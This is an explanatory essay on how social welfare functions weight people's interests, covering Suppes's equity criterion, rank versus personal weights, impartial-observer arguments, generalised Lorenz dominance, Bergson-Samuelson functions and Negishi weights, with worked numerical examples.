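# How to weight people's interests in social welfare when you do not know which position you will occupy

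## What does it mean to give people's interests weights?

A decision that affects many people usually leaves some of them better off and others worse off. Welfare economics and social choice theory study how to judge such decisions. They compare the possible outcomes with a *social welfare function*, a rule that uses information about how well each person fares to produce a single ranking of outcomes from socially best to worst. The information comes as a *welfare profile*, a list of numbers with one entry for each person. In the profile (1, 2, 4), the first person fares worst and the third fares best. Economists often call these numbers utilities.

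Every such rule sets how much one person's welfare counts against another's, even if nobody wrote the weights down. For example, according to a theorem in *Weighted utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the market*, competitive markets reach an allocation that maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities, with weights that follow "one dollar one vote" instead of "one person one vote".

### Three people and two outcomes

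In *Some Formal Models of Grading Principles*, Suppes (1966) imagined an administrator who has to divide a commodity among a group. With three people, two possible distributions are x = (1, 2, 4) and y = (4, 1, 1). Suppes's numbers are quantities of the commodity, but from here on they will stand for welfare. The two are different, since a fourth loaf of bread may do a person much less good than the first, but the arithmetic is the same.

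The least controversial way to rank distributions is the *Pareto principle*, which says that one outcome is socially better than another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Suppes, who called this the principle of unanimity, thought that any administrator who violated it "would be stoned out of office". But the principle is very weak. It does not rank x and y, because person 1 does better in y while persons 2 and 3 do better in x.

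Adding up the numbers ranks x above y, since the total is 7 for x and 6 for y. But suppose the administrator first multiplies each person's number by a weight, using 2 for person 1 and 1/3 each for persons 2 and 3. Then x scores 2 + 2/3 + 4/3 = 4 and y scores 8 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 8 2/3, so y is better.

Suppes uses the example to show that the Pareto principle does not determine a particular set of weights. Both methods satisfy the principle, because a sum with positive weights always rises when at least one entry in a list goes up and none goes down. Yet the two methods disagree about x and y. The principle rules out only negative weights and a weight of zero, under which an improvement for one person alone would not count. Suppes says only that the administrator would presumably choose the weights using some further principle of need or merit.

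### Weights on persons and weights on ranks

The 2 in Suppes's example is a *personal weight*, a multiplier that belongs to a particular person however well or badly off that person is. If persons 1 and 2 trade places in y, so that the profile becomes (1, 4, 1), the weighted score falls from 8 2/3 to 3 2/3, even though the pattern of welfare is the same and the unweighted sum is still 6.

*Anonymity* requires that swapping who gets what leaves the social ranking unchanged. A weighted sum of people's welfare satisfies anonymity if and only if every person has the same weight.

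Anonymity does not force all weights to be equal, however, because weights can attach to something other than persons. A *rank weight* is a multiplier for a place in the order from worst off to best off, whoever occupies that place. Take rank weights of 3 for the worst off, 2 for the middle and 1 for the best off. Then x scores 3 + 4 + 4 = 11. The entries of y in ascending order are 1, 1, 4, which gives 3 + 2 + 4 = 9, and every reshuffling of y gives 9 as well. In fact any positive rank weights would put x above y, since the two ordered lists differ only in the middle, where x has a 2 and y has a 1. (This observation lies behind Suppes's equity criterion, which ranks some pairs of outcomes without using weights.)

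At the extremes, a rule can depend only on the welfare of one named individual or only on the welfare of one position. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, compare these two kinds of rule and call the first a strong dictatorship. If person 1 is the dictator, y ranks above x, because person 1 has 4 in y and 1 in x. The best-known rule of the second kind is *maximin*, which ranks outcomes by the welfare of whoever is worst off. It ranks x and y equally, because the worst-off person has 1 in each. Maximin also ranks (1, 1, 4) and (1, 2, 4) equally, even though the second is better for one person and worse for nobody, so it violates the Pareto principle as stated above. *Leximin* avoids this by comparing the second-worst-off when the worst-off are tied, then the third, and so on. It ranks x above y.

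Rank weights have their own drawback: someone unaffected by a choice can change which option ranks higher. Suppose two people face a choice between (1, 12) and (5, 5), while a third person has the same welfare either way. With the rank weights 3, 2 and 1, the second option wins by 15 to 14 if the third person's welfare is 0, but the first wins by 47 to 45 if it is 20. Blackorby and Bossert discuss a condition that rules this out by requiring that unaffected people have no influence on how the options rank. A sum with fixed personal weights always satisfies this condition.

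### Comparing one person's welfare with another's

We can add person 1's welfare to person 2's only if we assume that the two numbers share a scale. Much of the theory concerns the extent to which they do, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* classifies the possibilities by which kinds of statements about welfare make sense.

A comparison of *levels* concerns who is better off. A doctor may be sure that one patient is in a worse state than another and still have no idea which of them a new drug would help more. A comparison of *differences* concerns whose gain or loss is larger. If a move from y to x makes person 1 lose 3, person 2 gain 1 and person 3 gain 3, the plain sum is higher for x because the gains total 4 and the loss is 3, regardless of who was better off to begin with. Finally, there may be *no comparison* of either kind between persons, in which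 case we know only how each person ranks the outcomes for himself or herself. A ballot, for example, records only that a voter prefers one candidate to another, so counting ballots can't show whether voters on the winning side gained more than those on the losing side lost.

We can test which comparisons between people a rule depends on by changing the welfare numbers in ways that should not matter. If only differences in welfare are comparable, each person's zero point is arbitrary, so adding 10 to person 1's welfare in both outcomes should not affect the ranking. The profiles become (11, 2, 4) and (14, 1, 1). The sum still ranks x first by a margin of 1, but maximin, which previously ranked the outcomes equally, now ranks x first. Maximin therefore depends on levels. If instead only levels are comparable, only the order of the numbers matters, so in a choice for two people between (1, 5)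 and (2, 3), we can replace the 5 with 3.5. The sum then switches from the first option, 6 to 5, to the second, 5 to 4.5. Maximin picks the second both times.

Weights depend on the units used to measure welfare. If person 1's welfare has no common unit with anyone else's, we may double all of person 1's numbers, which turns x into (2, 2, 4) and y into (8, 1, 1). The plain sum now favours y, 10 to 8, just as it would if we had given person 1 a weight of 2. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, raises this as a problem for a well-known argument for equal weights. Rescaling the individuals' utilities by different amounts leaves every premise of the argument true but makes the weights unequal. "Everyone counts equally" is therefore a definite instruction for adding up welfare only when there is a common unit.

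The table shows what each of the main rules requires. The last row is a *prioritarian* rule, which gives a gain more weight the worse off its recipient is. This version does so by adding up the square roots of people's welfare.

| Rule | Comparisons needed | Verdict on x = (1, 2, 4) and y = (4, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Dictatorship of person 1 | none | y |
| Maximin | levels | tie |
| Leximin | levels | x |
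| Plain (utilitarian) sum | differences | x, 7 to 6 |
| Sum with personal weights 2, 1/3, 1/3 | differences | y, 8 2/3 to 4 |
| Sum with rank weights 3, 2, 1 | levels and differences | x, 11 to 9 |
| Sum of square roots | levels, differences and a meaningful zero | x, about 4.4 to 4 |

The only rule in the table that works without comparisons between persons is a dictatorship. The reason is an impossibility theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. In Blackorby and Bossert's version, without such comparisons, only dictatorial rules count an improvement for everybody as a social improvement and avoid abrupt changes when welfare changes slightly. If the rule must also satisfy anonymity, no rule is left, even if abrupt changes are allowed. Measuring how much more each person prefers one outcome to another does not help as long as each person's welfare is on a separate scale.

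How bad this is depends on how far one thinks people's welfare can be compared. Sen (1999), in the Nobel lecture *The Possibility of Social Choice*, points out that few people would hesitate to say that the emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost. They can say this without placing every Roman on an exact scale of welfare. Sen calls this partial comparability and argues that rough comparisons are often enough to settle a social decision. They seem to be enough in Nero's case, but they are less reassuring for x and y, where the totals differ by 1 and a modest error about one person's unit would reverse the result.

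The traditional measures of how well off people are include pleasure and the satisfaction of desires. Sen worries that both make people who live with lasting deprivation look better off than they are, because such people often learn to take pleasure in small things and to want only what they can get. Expensive tastes raise the opposite problem. It is hardly obvious that a person content with cheap food and a person satisfied only by caviar are equally well off once each has the preferred meal. Some theorists measure resources or real opportunities instead. A social welfare function can use any of these measures, and the same weights can favour different people depending on which one is chosen.

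When both levels and differences are comparable, however, a 1978 theorem by Deschamps and Gevers, reported by Blackorby and Bossert, applies to groups of three or more. If a rule satisfies the Pareto principle, anonymity, the condition about bystanders, and a mild condition that excludes an extreme taste for inequality, it must be either leximin or a rule that follows the plain sum except perhaps where totals are tied. Anonymity rules out Suppes's unequal personal weights, but the theorem assumes anonymity, so someone who doubts that people should count equally will doubt that assumption too.

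### Judging without knowing who one is

One famous attempt to supply a reason starts from ignorance about one's own position. In 1945 the economist William Vickrey proposed judging an economy as a person would who had to choose which economy to join, with an equal chance of being each of its members. The economist John Harsanyi independently reached a similar idea in 1953, and later added that the imagined judge does not know even his or her own tastes. Harsanyi's theorem on this *impartial observer* is supposed to lead from there to utilitarianism. With an equal chance of being each of the three people, the observer can expect 7/3 from x and 2 from y, and so chooses x, which also has the larger sum. In 1971 the philosopher John Rawls also put the choosers of a just society behind a veil of ignorance, but denied that they had grounds for assigning any probabilities, equal or otherwise, to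 the positions they might occupy. Rawls's principle gives priority to the worst off.

All three were trying to capture impartiality, and Mongin argues that the word covers two different ideas here. One is treating people equally. A mother who divides an estate evenly among her children is impartial in this sense, even though she knows who each of them is. The other is judging without knowing which person one is. An observer can do that and still think some identities are more likely than others. If the chance of being person 1 is 3/4 and the chance of being each of the others is 1/8, the observer expects 1.5 from x and 3.25 from y, and picks y. These chances are in the same proportion as Suppes's weights and have the same effect.

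Mongin advises starting from ignorance alone and seeing whether equal treatment follows. If one instead assumes equal chances of occupying each position because equal treatment seems fair, the equal weights simply come from that assumption, and ignorance has done nothing to justify them.

So it remains open whether the weights are fixed by ignorance, by the theory of rational choice under risk, or by a moral judgement that somebody has to make and defend. A related question is whether probabilities should enter in another way, by giving more weight to the interests of people whom a decision is much more likely to affect. Both questions are now practical, because developers train AI systems on the preferences of many people who disagree. Any procedure that merges those preferences into one ranking of possible answers gives those people weights of some kind, and one can ask what the weights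 are and what they ought to be.

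## What does Suppes's equity criterion require?

Suppes's equity criterion ranks some outcomes impartially without requiring a choice of weights. It comes from the same 1966 article as the administrator's problem, in which Suppes tried to build a small theory of justice between two people. Suppes found it hard to devise general ethical rules even for simple two-person games, and offered the definitions as only a beginning.

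### The definition for two people

An outcome here is a pair of consequences, one for person I and one for person II. A judge, who may be one of the two, ranks all the consequences for both people in a single list. The list may contain ties, but the judge must be able to compare any two consequences, even when one is for person I and the other is for person II. For example, Suppes says that a man should think it better for a neighbour of equal economic status to receive a thousand dollars than to receive fifty dollars himself.

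Outcome x is then *more just than* outcome y, according to this judge, if at least one of these conditions holds:

- Person I's consequence in x is at least as good as person I's in y, person II's in x is at least as good as person II's in y, and at least one of them is better.
- Person I's consequence in x is at least as good as person II's in y, person II's in x is at least as good as person I's in y, and at least one of them is better.

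The swap is the new part of the condition. Without it, the condition has the form of the Pareto principle, except that the judge's ranking replaces the two people's own preferences. *Rank-dominance in income distributions* (Saposnik, 1981) gives an example with incomes. In x, person I gets 5 and person II gets 3. In y, person I gets 2 and person II gets 4. The Pareto principle does not rank these, because person I does better in x and person II does better in y. But a judge who thinks a larger income is better, whoever receives it, will find x more just, since 5 is more than 4 and 3 is more than 2.

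Judges with different lists can disagree about which outcome is more just, so Suppes defines a separate relation for each of the two people and proves that each is a *strict partial ordering*. Two outcomes cannot each be more just than the other (asymmetry), and if x is more just than y and y is more just than z, then x is more just than z (transitivity). The ordering is partial because it may leave some pairs unranked.

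Suppes's proof goes through the possible combinations of swapped and unswapped comparisons, but there is a shorter proof. An outcome's top is the better of its two consequences, and its bottom is the worse. At least one of the two conditions holds if and only if x's top and bottom are each at least as good as y's, and at least one is strictly better. Asymmetry follows immediately, and transitivity follows from chaining the comparisons of tops and bottoms separately.

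### More than two people

Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970; expanded edition 2017) gives a version of the criterion for any number of people, which is why economists often call it the Suppes-Sen grading principle. To apply it, one sorts the welfare levels in each outcome from worst off to best off and compares the two lists place by place. One outcome is better than another if it is at least as good in every place and better in at least one.

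Under Suppes's criterion, the profile x = (1, 2, 4) is better than y = (4, 1, 1) because, when each is sorted from lowest to highest, they differ only in the middle place, where x has 2 and y has 1.

The same verdict follows from anonymity and the Pareto principle. Anonymity implies that y is exactly as good as its reshuffled version (1, 1, 4), and the Pareto principle implies that (1, 2, 4) is better than (1, 1, 4). So anyone who accepts both principles and wants a consistent ranking has to put x above y. Suppes's criterion consists of all the verdicts that follow in this way.

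The personal weights 2, 1/3 and 1/3 gave the opposite verdict. Any unequal personal weights cause the same trouble if people's welfare is on a common scale, whereas positive rank weights never do:

- If person i has a larger weight than person j, give i a welfare of 1 and everyone else 0. Swapping i and j lowers the weighted sum, so anonymity fails.
- A sum with positive rank weights depends only on the sorted profile and rises whenever an entry in it rises, so it always agrees with the criterion.

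This is not an argument against someone who thinks that person 1 should count for more, because such a person rejects anonymity and therefore the criterion. But it does limit the possible reasons for that view. Suppes's administrator might have given person 1 a larger weight because of greater need. Once the numbers measure welfare instead of loaves of bread, they should already reflect how much good a loaf does each person, so need in that sense is no longer a reason for a personal weight, though merit still could be.

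### Agreement among all impartial rules

Suppes's criterion ranks one outcome above another exactly when every social welfare function that satisfies anonymity and the Pareto principle does so. The table in the previous section fits this, since every rule in it that failed to rank x above y violates one of the two principles.

Every such function must agree with the criterion, as shown above. *Utilitarianism or Welfarism* (Gravel and Moyes 2011) gives a short proof of the converse. Suppose y has the higher number in some place, say the third from the bottom. A rule that ranks outcomes only by the welfare of whoever is third from the bottom is anonymous, never counts an improvement as a loss, and ranks y above x. It ignores improvements in other places, but we can give each of those places a positive rank weight small enough not to change the ranking. So whenever x does not do at least as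 well as y in every place, at least one acceptable rule ranks y above x.

Saposnik had earlier proved that it is enough to check a much smaller family of rules, those that apply the same increasing function to each person's income and add up the results. If all of these rules rank x at least as high as y, then so does every other anonymous rule that never counts a higher income as a loss. An adviser who is unsure which increasing function to use can therefore consider only sums, provided the adviser accepts only rankings that hold for all such functions.

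### A lottery over positions

Saposnik's theorem also connects the criterion with not knowing one's own position. If someone has an equal chance of occupying each position in an outcome, their chance of having a welfare of at least 2 is 2/3 in x but only 1/3 in y. Their chance of having at least 1 is the same in both outcomes, and so is their chance of having at least 4.

One option is better than another by *first-order stochastic dominance* if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every welfare level, and a higher chance of reaching some level. With equal chances of all positions, this is the same as Suppes's criterion. If x is at least as good as y in each place, then at least as many people reach any given level in x as in y. If y is better in some place, then more people in y than in x reach the welfare level of whoever occupies that place in y, so x does not dominate.

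Anyone who prefers more welfare to less should choose the dominant lottery. Suppose a single random draw picks a place, and the person gets whatever that place holds in the chosen outcome. Whichever place is drawn, x gives at least as much as y, so the choice doesn't depend on how much the person dislikes risk. Saposnik contrasts this with Rawls's maximin rule, which can be understood as assuming that one will end up in the lowest place.

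For other pairs, such as (1, 9) and (4, 4), the choice depends on attitudes to risk. Someone who cares only about average welfare picks (1, 9), because its average is 5 rather than 4. Someone who values each level of welfare at its square root is indifferent, because 1 + 3 = 2 + 2. Someone more averse to risk, who values each level at its logarithm for instance, picks (4, 4). Suppes's criterion leaves this pair unranked, because (4, 4) is better in the worse-off position and (1, 9) is better in the better-off position.

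But the lottery argument depends on *equal* chances. In the previous section, an observer with a 3/4 chance of being person 1 preferred y to x, even though x is better by the criterion. The chances need not be equal if they attach to places instead of persons, because x is at least as good as y in every place, but then the observer is already treating the people as interchangeable. So the lottery helps us picture anonymity without taking a stand on risk, but it does not derive anonymity from ignorance alone.

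The people who face the lottery need not have the same attitude to risk either. Saposnik (1988), in *The distribution of income, incomplete information and the rank and Pareto criteria*, considers people who maximise expected utility but have incomplete information about their own positions in the income distribution. If one distribution is better than another at every position, it is also better by the Pareto principle when each person judges it by his or her own expected utility. Saposnik suggests that income distributions can therefore be evaluated without comparing utilities between people. That seems right as long as a position is just an amount of money. If a position also includes the holder's health or tastes, someone has to decide whether being a healthy person with a low income is better than being an ill person with a high one, which again requires a comparison between people.

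### Does the criterion help people decide?

Suppes imagined two people in a dispute who appoint an arbitrator they both trust. Person I could get a trip to Hawaii or to New York, and person II a trip to Florida or to Chicago. The arbitrator knows both people and finds it easy to rank the four trips from best to worst: Hawaii for person I, Florida for person II, New York for person I, and Chicago for person II. But the arbitrator finds it difficult to compare the outcome of Hawaii and Chicago with the outcome of New York and Florida. Suppes used this to explain why it can make sense to rank the individual consequences before ranking the outcomes. The criterion does not settle the difficult comparison, because Hawaii and Chicago are the best and worst of the four trips, just as (1, 9) contains both the highest and lowest numbers when compared with (4, 4).

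Suppes applied his criterion mainly to the *prisoner's dilemma*, a puzzle in game theory. Two suspects each decide whether to confess, without being able to talk to each other. The table shows the outcome for person I, then for person II.

| | II confesses | II does not confess |
|---|---|---|
| **I confesses** | reduced sentence, reduced sentence | no conviction, maximum sentence |
| **I does not confess** | maximum sentence, no conviction | vagrancy conviction, vagrancy conviction |

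A minor conviction for vagrancy is better for a suspect than a reduced sentence but worse than no conviction. Each suspect is better off confessing whatever the other does, so both confess and get reduced sentences, although both would have preferred the vagrancy convictions.

Suppes's criterion ranks only one pair of these four outcomes. Two vagrancy convictions are more just than two reduced sentences, which the Pareto principle already implies. The outcomes in which one suspect goes free and the other gets the maximum sentence are not comparable with each other or with the other two outcomes.

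*On evaluating income distributions* (Saposnik 1983) helps to explain why the criterion adds so little here. It shows that when each attainable distribution is compared with all the others, Suppes's criterion and the Pareto principle eliminate exactly the same ones, provided the set satisfies a symmetry condition. Under this condition, which Saposnik calls equal opportunity, every reshuffling of an attainable distribution is also attainable. If x beats y place by place, then some reshuffling of x beats y person by person, and since that reshuffling is attainable, the Pareto principle eliminates y as well. For instance, if (1, 2, 4) is attainable, then so is (4, 1, 2), and the Pareto principle rejects (4, 1, 1). The prisoner's dilemma has this symmetry because the suspects can trade fates, and so does dividing a fixed sum of money in any way one likes. Suppes's criterion can eliminate more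 than the Pareto principle when the gains can't simply go to someone else, as when a treatment would help only patients with a particular disease.

Suppes added a rule of behaviour so that such a sparse ordering could guide choices. An outcome is admissible if no available outcome is more just. Under this rule, a player should choose a strategy that leads to an admissible outcome whatever the other player does, if such a strategy exists. In the prisoner's dilemma, not confessing is such a strategy, and if both players follow the rule, they get the vagrancy convictions.

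Suppes saw that a player who follows this rule against a purely self-interested opponent will get the maximum sentence. He was not sure whether this counts against the theory or is just a case of a fair person losing out. He suggested that a fair person may do as well in the long run as a self-interested one, provided that others know the fair person's standards.

The article ends with a more damaging example. The version below replaces Suppes's letters for the consequences with numbers that show only their order, from 7 for the best to 1 for the worst.

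| | II chooses A | II chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **I chooses 1** | (7, 1) | (5, 4) |
| **I chooses 2** | (3, 6) | (5, 2) |

The only inadmissible outcome is (5, 2), since (5, 4) and (3, 6) are both more just. Person I can be sure of avoiding it by choosing 1, and person II by choosing A. So if both follow the rule, the outcome is (7, 1). The solution in ordinary game theory is (5, 4), because it is the only outcome from which neither player could do better by changing strategy alone (a *Nash equilibrium*). This seemed fairer to Suppes than (7, 1), and he concluded that his theory gives satisfactory answers for perhaps only a small part of all such games.

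The fault seems to lie more in the rule of behaviour than in the criterion, which never ranks (7, 1) above (5, 4). The rule treats all admissible outcomes as equally acceptable, even though an outcome can be admissible merely because one person does extremely well in it. Suppes also acknowledged the underlying problem that a partial ordering is too little to build an elaborate theory on. The theory of rational choice had progressed by finding assumptions under which utility and probability can be measured, but Suppes could not find plausible assumptions that would do the same for justice.

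### Whose tastes does the judge use?

The judge's list can itself be unfair. Suppose the judge ranks every consequence for himself above every consequence for the other person. The swapped condition can then never hold, because it requires some consequence for the other person to be at least as good as some consequence for the judge. That leaves only the unswapped condition, so the judge can satisfy the definition without ever treating the two people as equals. Suppes conceded that the theory works only if the rankings it starts from already meet certain standards of justice, but he had no interesting formal standards to propose.

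Sen pointed out a problem that arises even when the judge has no such bias. One way to fill in his example about pork and beef is to suppose that a Muslim eats beef but not pork, and a Hindu eats pork but not beef. In outcome x, the Muslim gets one serving of beef and the Hindu one serving of pork. In outcome y, the Muslim gets two servings of pork and the Hindu two of beef. Both prefer x, since neither will eat what y provides.

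Now suppose the Muslim is the judge and imagines himself in each position with his own tastes. He prefers two servings of beef to one, and pork is worthless to him. Both outcomes contain some pork, but y contains two servings of beef and x only one, so he finds y more just. The Hindu, reasoning in the same way about pork, also finds y more just. Both judges treat the two positions impartially, in a sense, but they recommend an outcome that neither of them wants.

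Sen repairs the criterion by requiring the judge to evaluate each position with the tastes of the person who holds it. Economists call this requirement the *axiom of identity*. Every judge must now rank being the Muslim with beef above being the Muslim with pork, and being the Hindu with pork above being the Hindu with beef. Outcome x is therefore more just than y without any swapping of positions, and by asymmetry y cannot also be more just than x. More generally, the axiom guarantees that the criterion never conflicts with the Pareto principle.

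Sen's later formulation, in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics*, builds this in by ranking positions such as "being person i in outcome x" by how well off that person is, not by what the judge would enjoy. (Harsanyi's impartial observer relies on the same kind of comparison, known as extended preferences.) But the axiom of identity only fixes how the judge compares two positions of the *same* person. It leaves open whether a Muslim with one serving of beef is better off than a Hindu with one serving of pork, and judges who disagree about that may also disagree about what is just.

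### Generalised Lorenz dominance

Ranking more pairs requires another assumption. One option is to still use only comparisons of who is better off than whom. Sen considers a condition of this kind for two people whose interests conflict. If one of them is worse off than the other in both outcomes, the outcome that person prefers is at least as good. In Suppes's last game, this makes (5, 4) at least as good as (7, 1), because person II is worse off than person I in both and prefers (5, 4). Together with Suppes's criterion and some standard conditions, Sen's condition leads to leximin for two people. But under leximin the size of gains and losses no longer matters, so (4.01, 4.02) ranks above (4, 1000).

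The other option uses differences in welfare and is more cautious. *Generalised Lorenz dominance* compares running totals from the bottom up: the welfare of the worst-off person, then the combined welfare of the two worst off, and so on up to the whole group. One outcome is at least as good as another if all of its running totals are at least as high. An outcome that is better by Suppes's criterion always passes this test, but the test also ranks some pairs that Suppes's criterion does not. For example, it ranks (5, 5) above (1, 9), because the running totals are 5 and 10 for the first and 1 and 10 for the second.

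The additional assumption is that transfers from better-off to worse-off people are not harmful. Le Breton (1991), in *Stochastic Orders in Welfare Economics*, describes a *Pigou-Dalton transfer*, which moves an amount of income no larger than the gap between two people from the richer to the poorer. If welfare is transferred instead, moving 4 units turns (1, 9) into (5, 5). Any sequence of such transfers keeps the total the same and leads to a distribution at least as good by the generalised Lorenz test.

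Like Suppes's criterion, generalised Lorenz dominance can be stated as agreement among rules. Each rule applies the same increasing function to everyone's welfare and adds up the results, but the function must now also be *concave*, so that each further unit of welfare counts for no more than the one before. Trannoy and Weymark (2007), in *Dominance Criteria for Critical-Level Generalized Utilitarianism*, report the theorem that generalised Lorenz dominance holds exactly when all such rules agree, and trace its fixed-population version to work by Tomić in 1949. They describe a planner who wants a ranking with widespread support and therefore keeps only the verdicts on which all these rules agree. In the lottery over positions, these are the verdicts shared by everyone who is risk-neutral or risk-averse.

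For two people with sorted welfare a and b, and rank weights v for the worse off and w for the better off, the weighted sum is va + wb. This equals (v − w)a + w(a + b), which is a weighted sum of the running totals a and a + b. If v ≥ w ≥ 0, neither of the new weights is negative, so higher running totals can never reduce the weighted sum. The same rearrangement works for larger groups. Generalised Lorenz dominance therefore agrees with all positive rank weights that never give a better-off place more weight than a worse-off one, while Suppes's criterion agrees with all positive rank weights.

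Generalised Lorenz dominance, the stronger test, needs more information about welfare than Suppes's criterion does. If we only know who is better off than whom, the squares of the welfare numbers represent that information just as well as the originals. Squaring turns (1, 9) into (1, 81) and (5, 5) into (25, 25). The unequal outcome now has the higher total, 82 to 50, so generalised Lorenz dominance no longer ranks the two. Suppes's criterion ranks outcomes the same way after any order-preserving rescaling applied to all the numbers, because every place-by-place comparison stays the same.

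Even with full information, generalised Lorenz dominance does not rank (1, 9) against (4, 4). The worst-off person has more in (4, 4), but the total is 8 instead of 10. With rank weights, (4, 4) wins if the ratio of the bottom place's weight to the top place's weight is above 5/3, and (1, 9) wins if it is below 5/3. Aversion to inequality requires only that this ratio be at least 1, so ranking the pair requires a more specific social welfare function.

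## Who sets the weights in a Bergson-Samuelson welfare function?

In 1938 the economist Abram Bergson proposed a general way to rank outcomes such as (1, 9) and (4, 4). Someone makes an ethical judgement about how one person's gains trade off against another's, expresses it as a mathematical function, and prefers the outcome with the higher value. Paul Samuelson developed the proposal in a 1947 book, and economists now call such functions *Bergson-Samuelson functions*.

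Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, set out how the construction works. Bergson started with a function E that gives every allocation of goods and work a number, with higher numbers for better allocations. Only the order of the numbers matters. He then assumed the Pareto principle, and also that society is indifferent between two allocations whenever every individual is. Allocations that give each person the same utility must then have the same value of E, so E depends on an allocation only through people's utilities. We can therefore write it as

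W(U₁, U₂, …, Uₙ),

where U₁ is person 1's utility and so on, and W rises whenever one person's utility rises and nobody's falls.

Economics does not settle the shape of W beyond this. Samuelson wrote in 1947 that "any possible opinion is admissible", and he thought economists could study the consequences of a value judgement without sharing it. According to *Individualism and Ethics* (Backhouse, Baujard and Nishizawa, 2021), he took from his teacher Frank Knight the view that welfare judgements have to rest on ethical assumptions. Even the Pareto principle is optional. In *Abram Bergson*, a memoir of his friend, Samuelson points out that Bergson's approach also allows ethical codes that impose duties on people regardless of their preferences.

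### The weight is a slope

The weighted sum is one member of this family. The table compares two weighted sums with two rules that are not weighted sums. The last two columns show how much a small gain in person 1's utility adds to W, divided by how much an equal gain for person 2 adds.

| W | Value at (1, 9) | Value at (4, 4) | Relative weight of person 1 at (1, 9) | Relative weight of person 1 at (4, 4) |
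|---|---|---|---|---|
| U₁ + U₂ | 10 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 2U₁ + U₂ | 11 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| √U₁ + √U₂ | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| U₁ × U₂ | 9 | 16 | 9 | 1 |

Lange (1942), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, called the slope of W with respect to a person's utility that person's *marginal social significance*. In a weighted sum, this slope is constant, so a person's weight does not depend on anyone's utility. In the other two rules, it changes with the utility profile. With the product, person 1's weight is person 2's utility, so person 1 counts nine times as much as person 2 at (1, 9) and equally at (4, 4). These two rules satisfy anonymity, even though they give people unequal weights wherever their utilities differ.

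So the question "how much does person 1 count?" has a single answer only for weighted sums. (Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, which starts from assumptions about choice under risk, is an attempt to show that W must be one.)

The slope also depends on which numbers represent utility. Suppose W is U₁ + U₂ and an economist measures person 1's utility by its square, V₁. V₁ represents the same preferences, since it is higher exactly when U₁ is. To keep the same ranking of allocations, the economist has to replace W with √V₁ + U₂, which is no longer a plain sum of the two utility numbers.

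### The social value of extra income

Let W₁ be the slope of W with respect to person 1's utility, and let m₁ be person 1's marginal utility of income, meaning the utility that person 1 gets from one more pound. An extra pound for person 1 then raises W by about W₁ × m₁. Moving a pound from person 2 to person 1 changes W by

W₁ × m₁ − W₂ × m₂.

If moving a pound from one person to another would change social welfare, then a transfer in one direction or the other would raise it. At the best distribution, no such transfer can raise welfare, so an extra pound has the same social value whoever receives it. The argument assumes that a government can move income around without shrinking the total, and it needs some adjustment if higher taxes make people work less.

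The condition doesn't depend on how we measure utility. If we double all of person 1's utility numbers, m₁ doubles and W₁ halves, which leaves their product unchanged.

The condition implies equal incomes only with further assumptions. Lange assumed that everyone has the same social significance and that marginal utility depends on income in the same way for everyone. If marginal utility also falls as income rises, the condition holds only when all incomes are equal. Lange counted leisure, safety and pleasant work as part of income, so people could still earn different amounts of money if they chose different jobs for these benefits.

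Lange did not think anyone could observe marginal utilities. He thought that in practice legislators judge directly how much an extra dollar matters at different incomes, for instance when they write income tax law. The theory can then be used to check whether their judgments are consistent. If a society claims to count everyone equally and assumes that people benefit from money in the same way, it cannot also hold that its unequal incomes are ideal. It could defend the inequality by arguing that redistribution would shrink the total, but that is different from saying that the rich deserve more weight.

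### Every efficient outcome has its weights

Suppose two people share £100 and each person's utility is the square root of their income. Every division of the full £100 is *efficient*, meaning that nobody can gain unless someone else loses. The best division depends on the weights. If welfare is a weighted sum of utilities, the condition above implies that the ratio of the two incomes should equal the square of the ratio of the weights.

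| Weights | Best division | Utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | £50 and £50 | 7.1 and 7.1 |
| 2 and 1 | £80 and £20 | 8.9 and 4.5 |
| 3 and 1 | £90 and £10 | 9.5 and 3.2 |

For every efficient division here, there is a pair of weights that selects it. We can plot person 1's utility on one axis and person 2's on the other, and shade every attainable combination, including those that waste some money. The shaded set is *convex*, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The combinations that are better for both people than a given efficient point lie above it and to its right, and none of them is attainable. Because the shaded set is convex, we can draw a straight line through the efficient point with the attainable combinations on one side and the better ones on the other. This line cannot slope upwards, or it would cut through the better combinations. If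 it slopes downwards, all the combinations on it have the same weighted sum for some pair of positive weights. Everything attainable is on or below the line, so the efficient point maximises that sum. The line can also be vertical or horizontal, in which case one weight is zero. In this example, that happens if one person gets the whole £100.

The argument fails if the set is not convex. Suppose the only options are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). Then (4, 4) is efficient, since neither of the others is better for both people. But no weighted sum selects it. With equal weights it scores 8 against 10, and with unequal weights it loses by more to the option that favours the person with the larger weight. Someone who wants to recommend (4, 4) needs a Bergson-Samuelson function that is not a weighted sum, such as the product, which gives it 16 and the others 0.

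In the convex case, the result makes weighted sums look more authoritative than they are. Even a division of £99 and £1 maximises some weighted sum, so maximising one is no reason to think an outcome fair unless the weights can be defended.

### Dollars and votes

For example, *Weighted utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the market* discusses a 1960 result by the economist Takashi Negishi, which identifies the weighted sum of utilities that a competitive market outcome maximises. The weights are set to make the existing distribution best, which requires weight times marginal utility of income to be the same for everyone. Each person's *Negishi weight* is therefore 1 divided by his or her marginal utility of income. If person 1 has £80 and person 2 has £20 in the example above, an extra pound gives person 1 half as much utility, so person 1's Negishi weight is twice as large.

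If utility is the logarithm of income, marginal utility is 1 divided by income, and its inverse, the Negishi weight, is income itself. Hence the phrase "one dollar one vote", which is exact only for logarithmic utility. If utility is the square root of income, someone with four times the income gets only twice the weight, though the rich still count for more. The market may not be the source of this inequality. Trade starts from what people already own and benefits everyone involved, so it takes the initial inequality as given.

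Negishi introduced the weights as a mathematical device for proving that market equilibria exist, but some climate modellers use them to recommend policy. With equal weights, the best policy in such a model would be to move wealth from rich regions to poor ones immediately, whatever happened to the climate. Modellers who consider this impractical can use Negishi weights to take existing inequality as given. That may be a reasonable way to isolate the climate question, but it also gives a dollar of damage in a poor country no more weight than a dollar of damage in a rich one, which many people would dispute.

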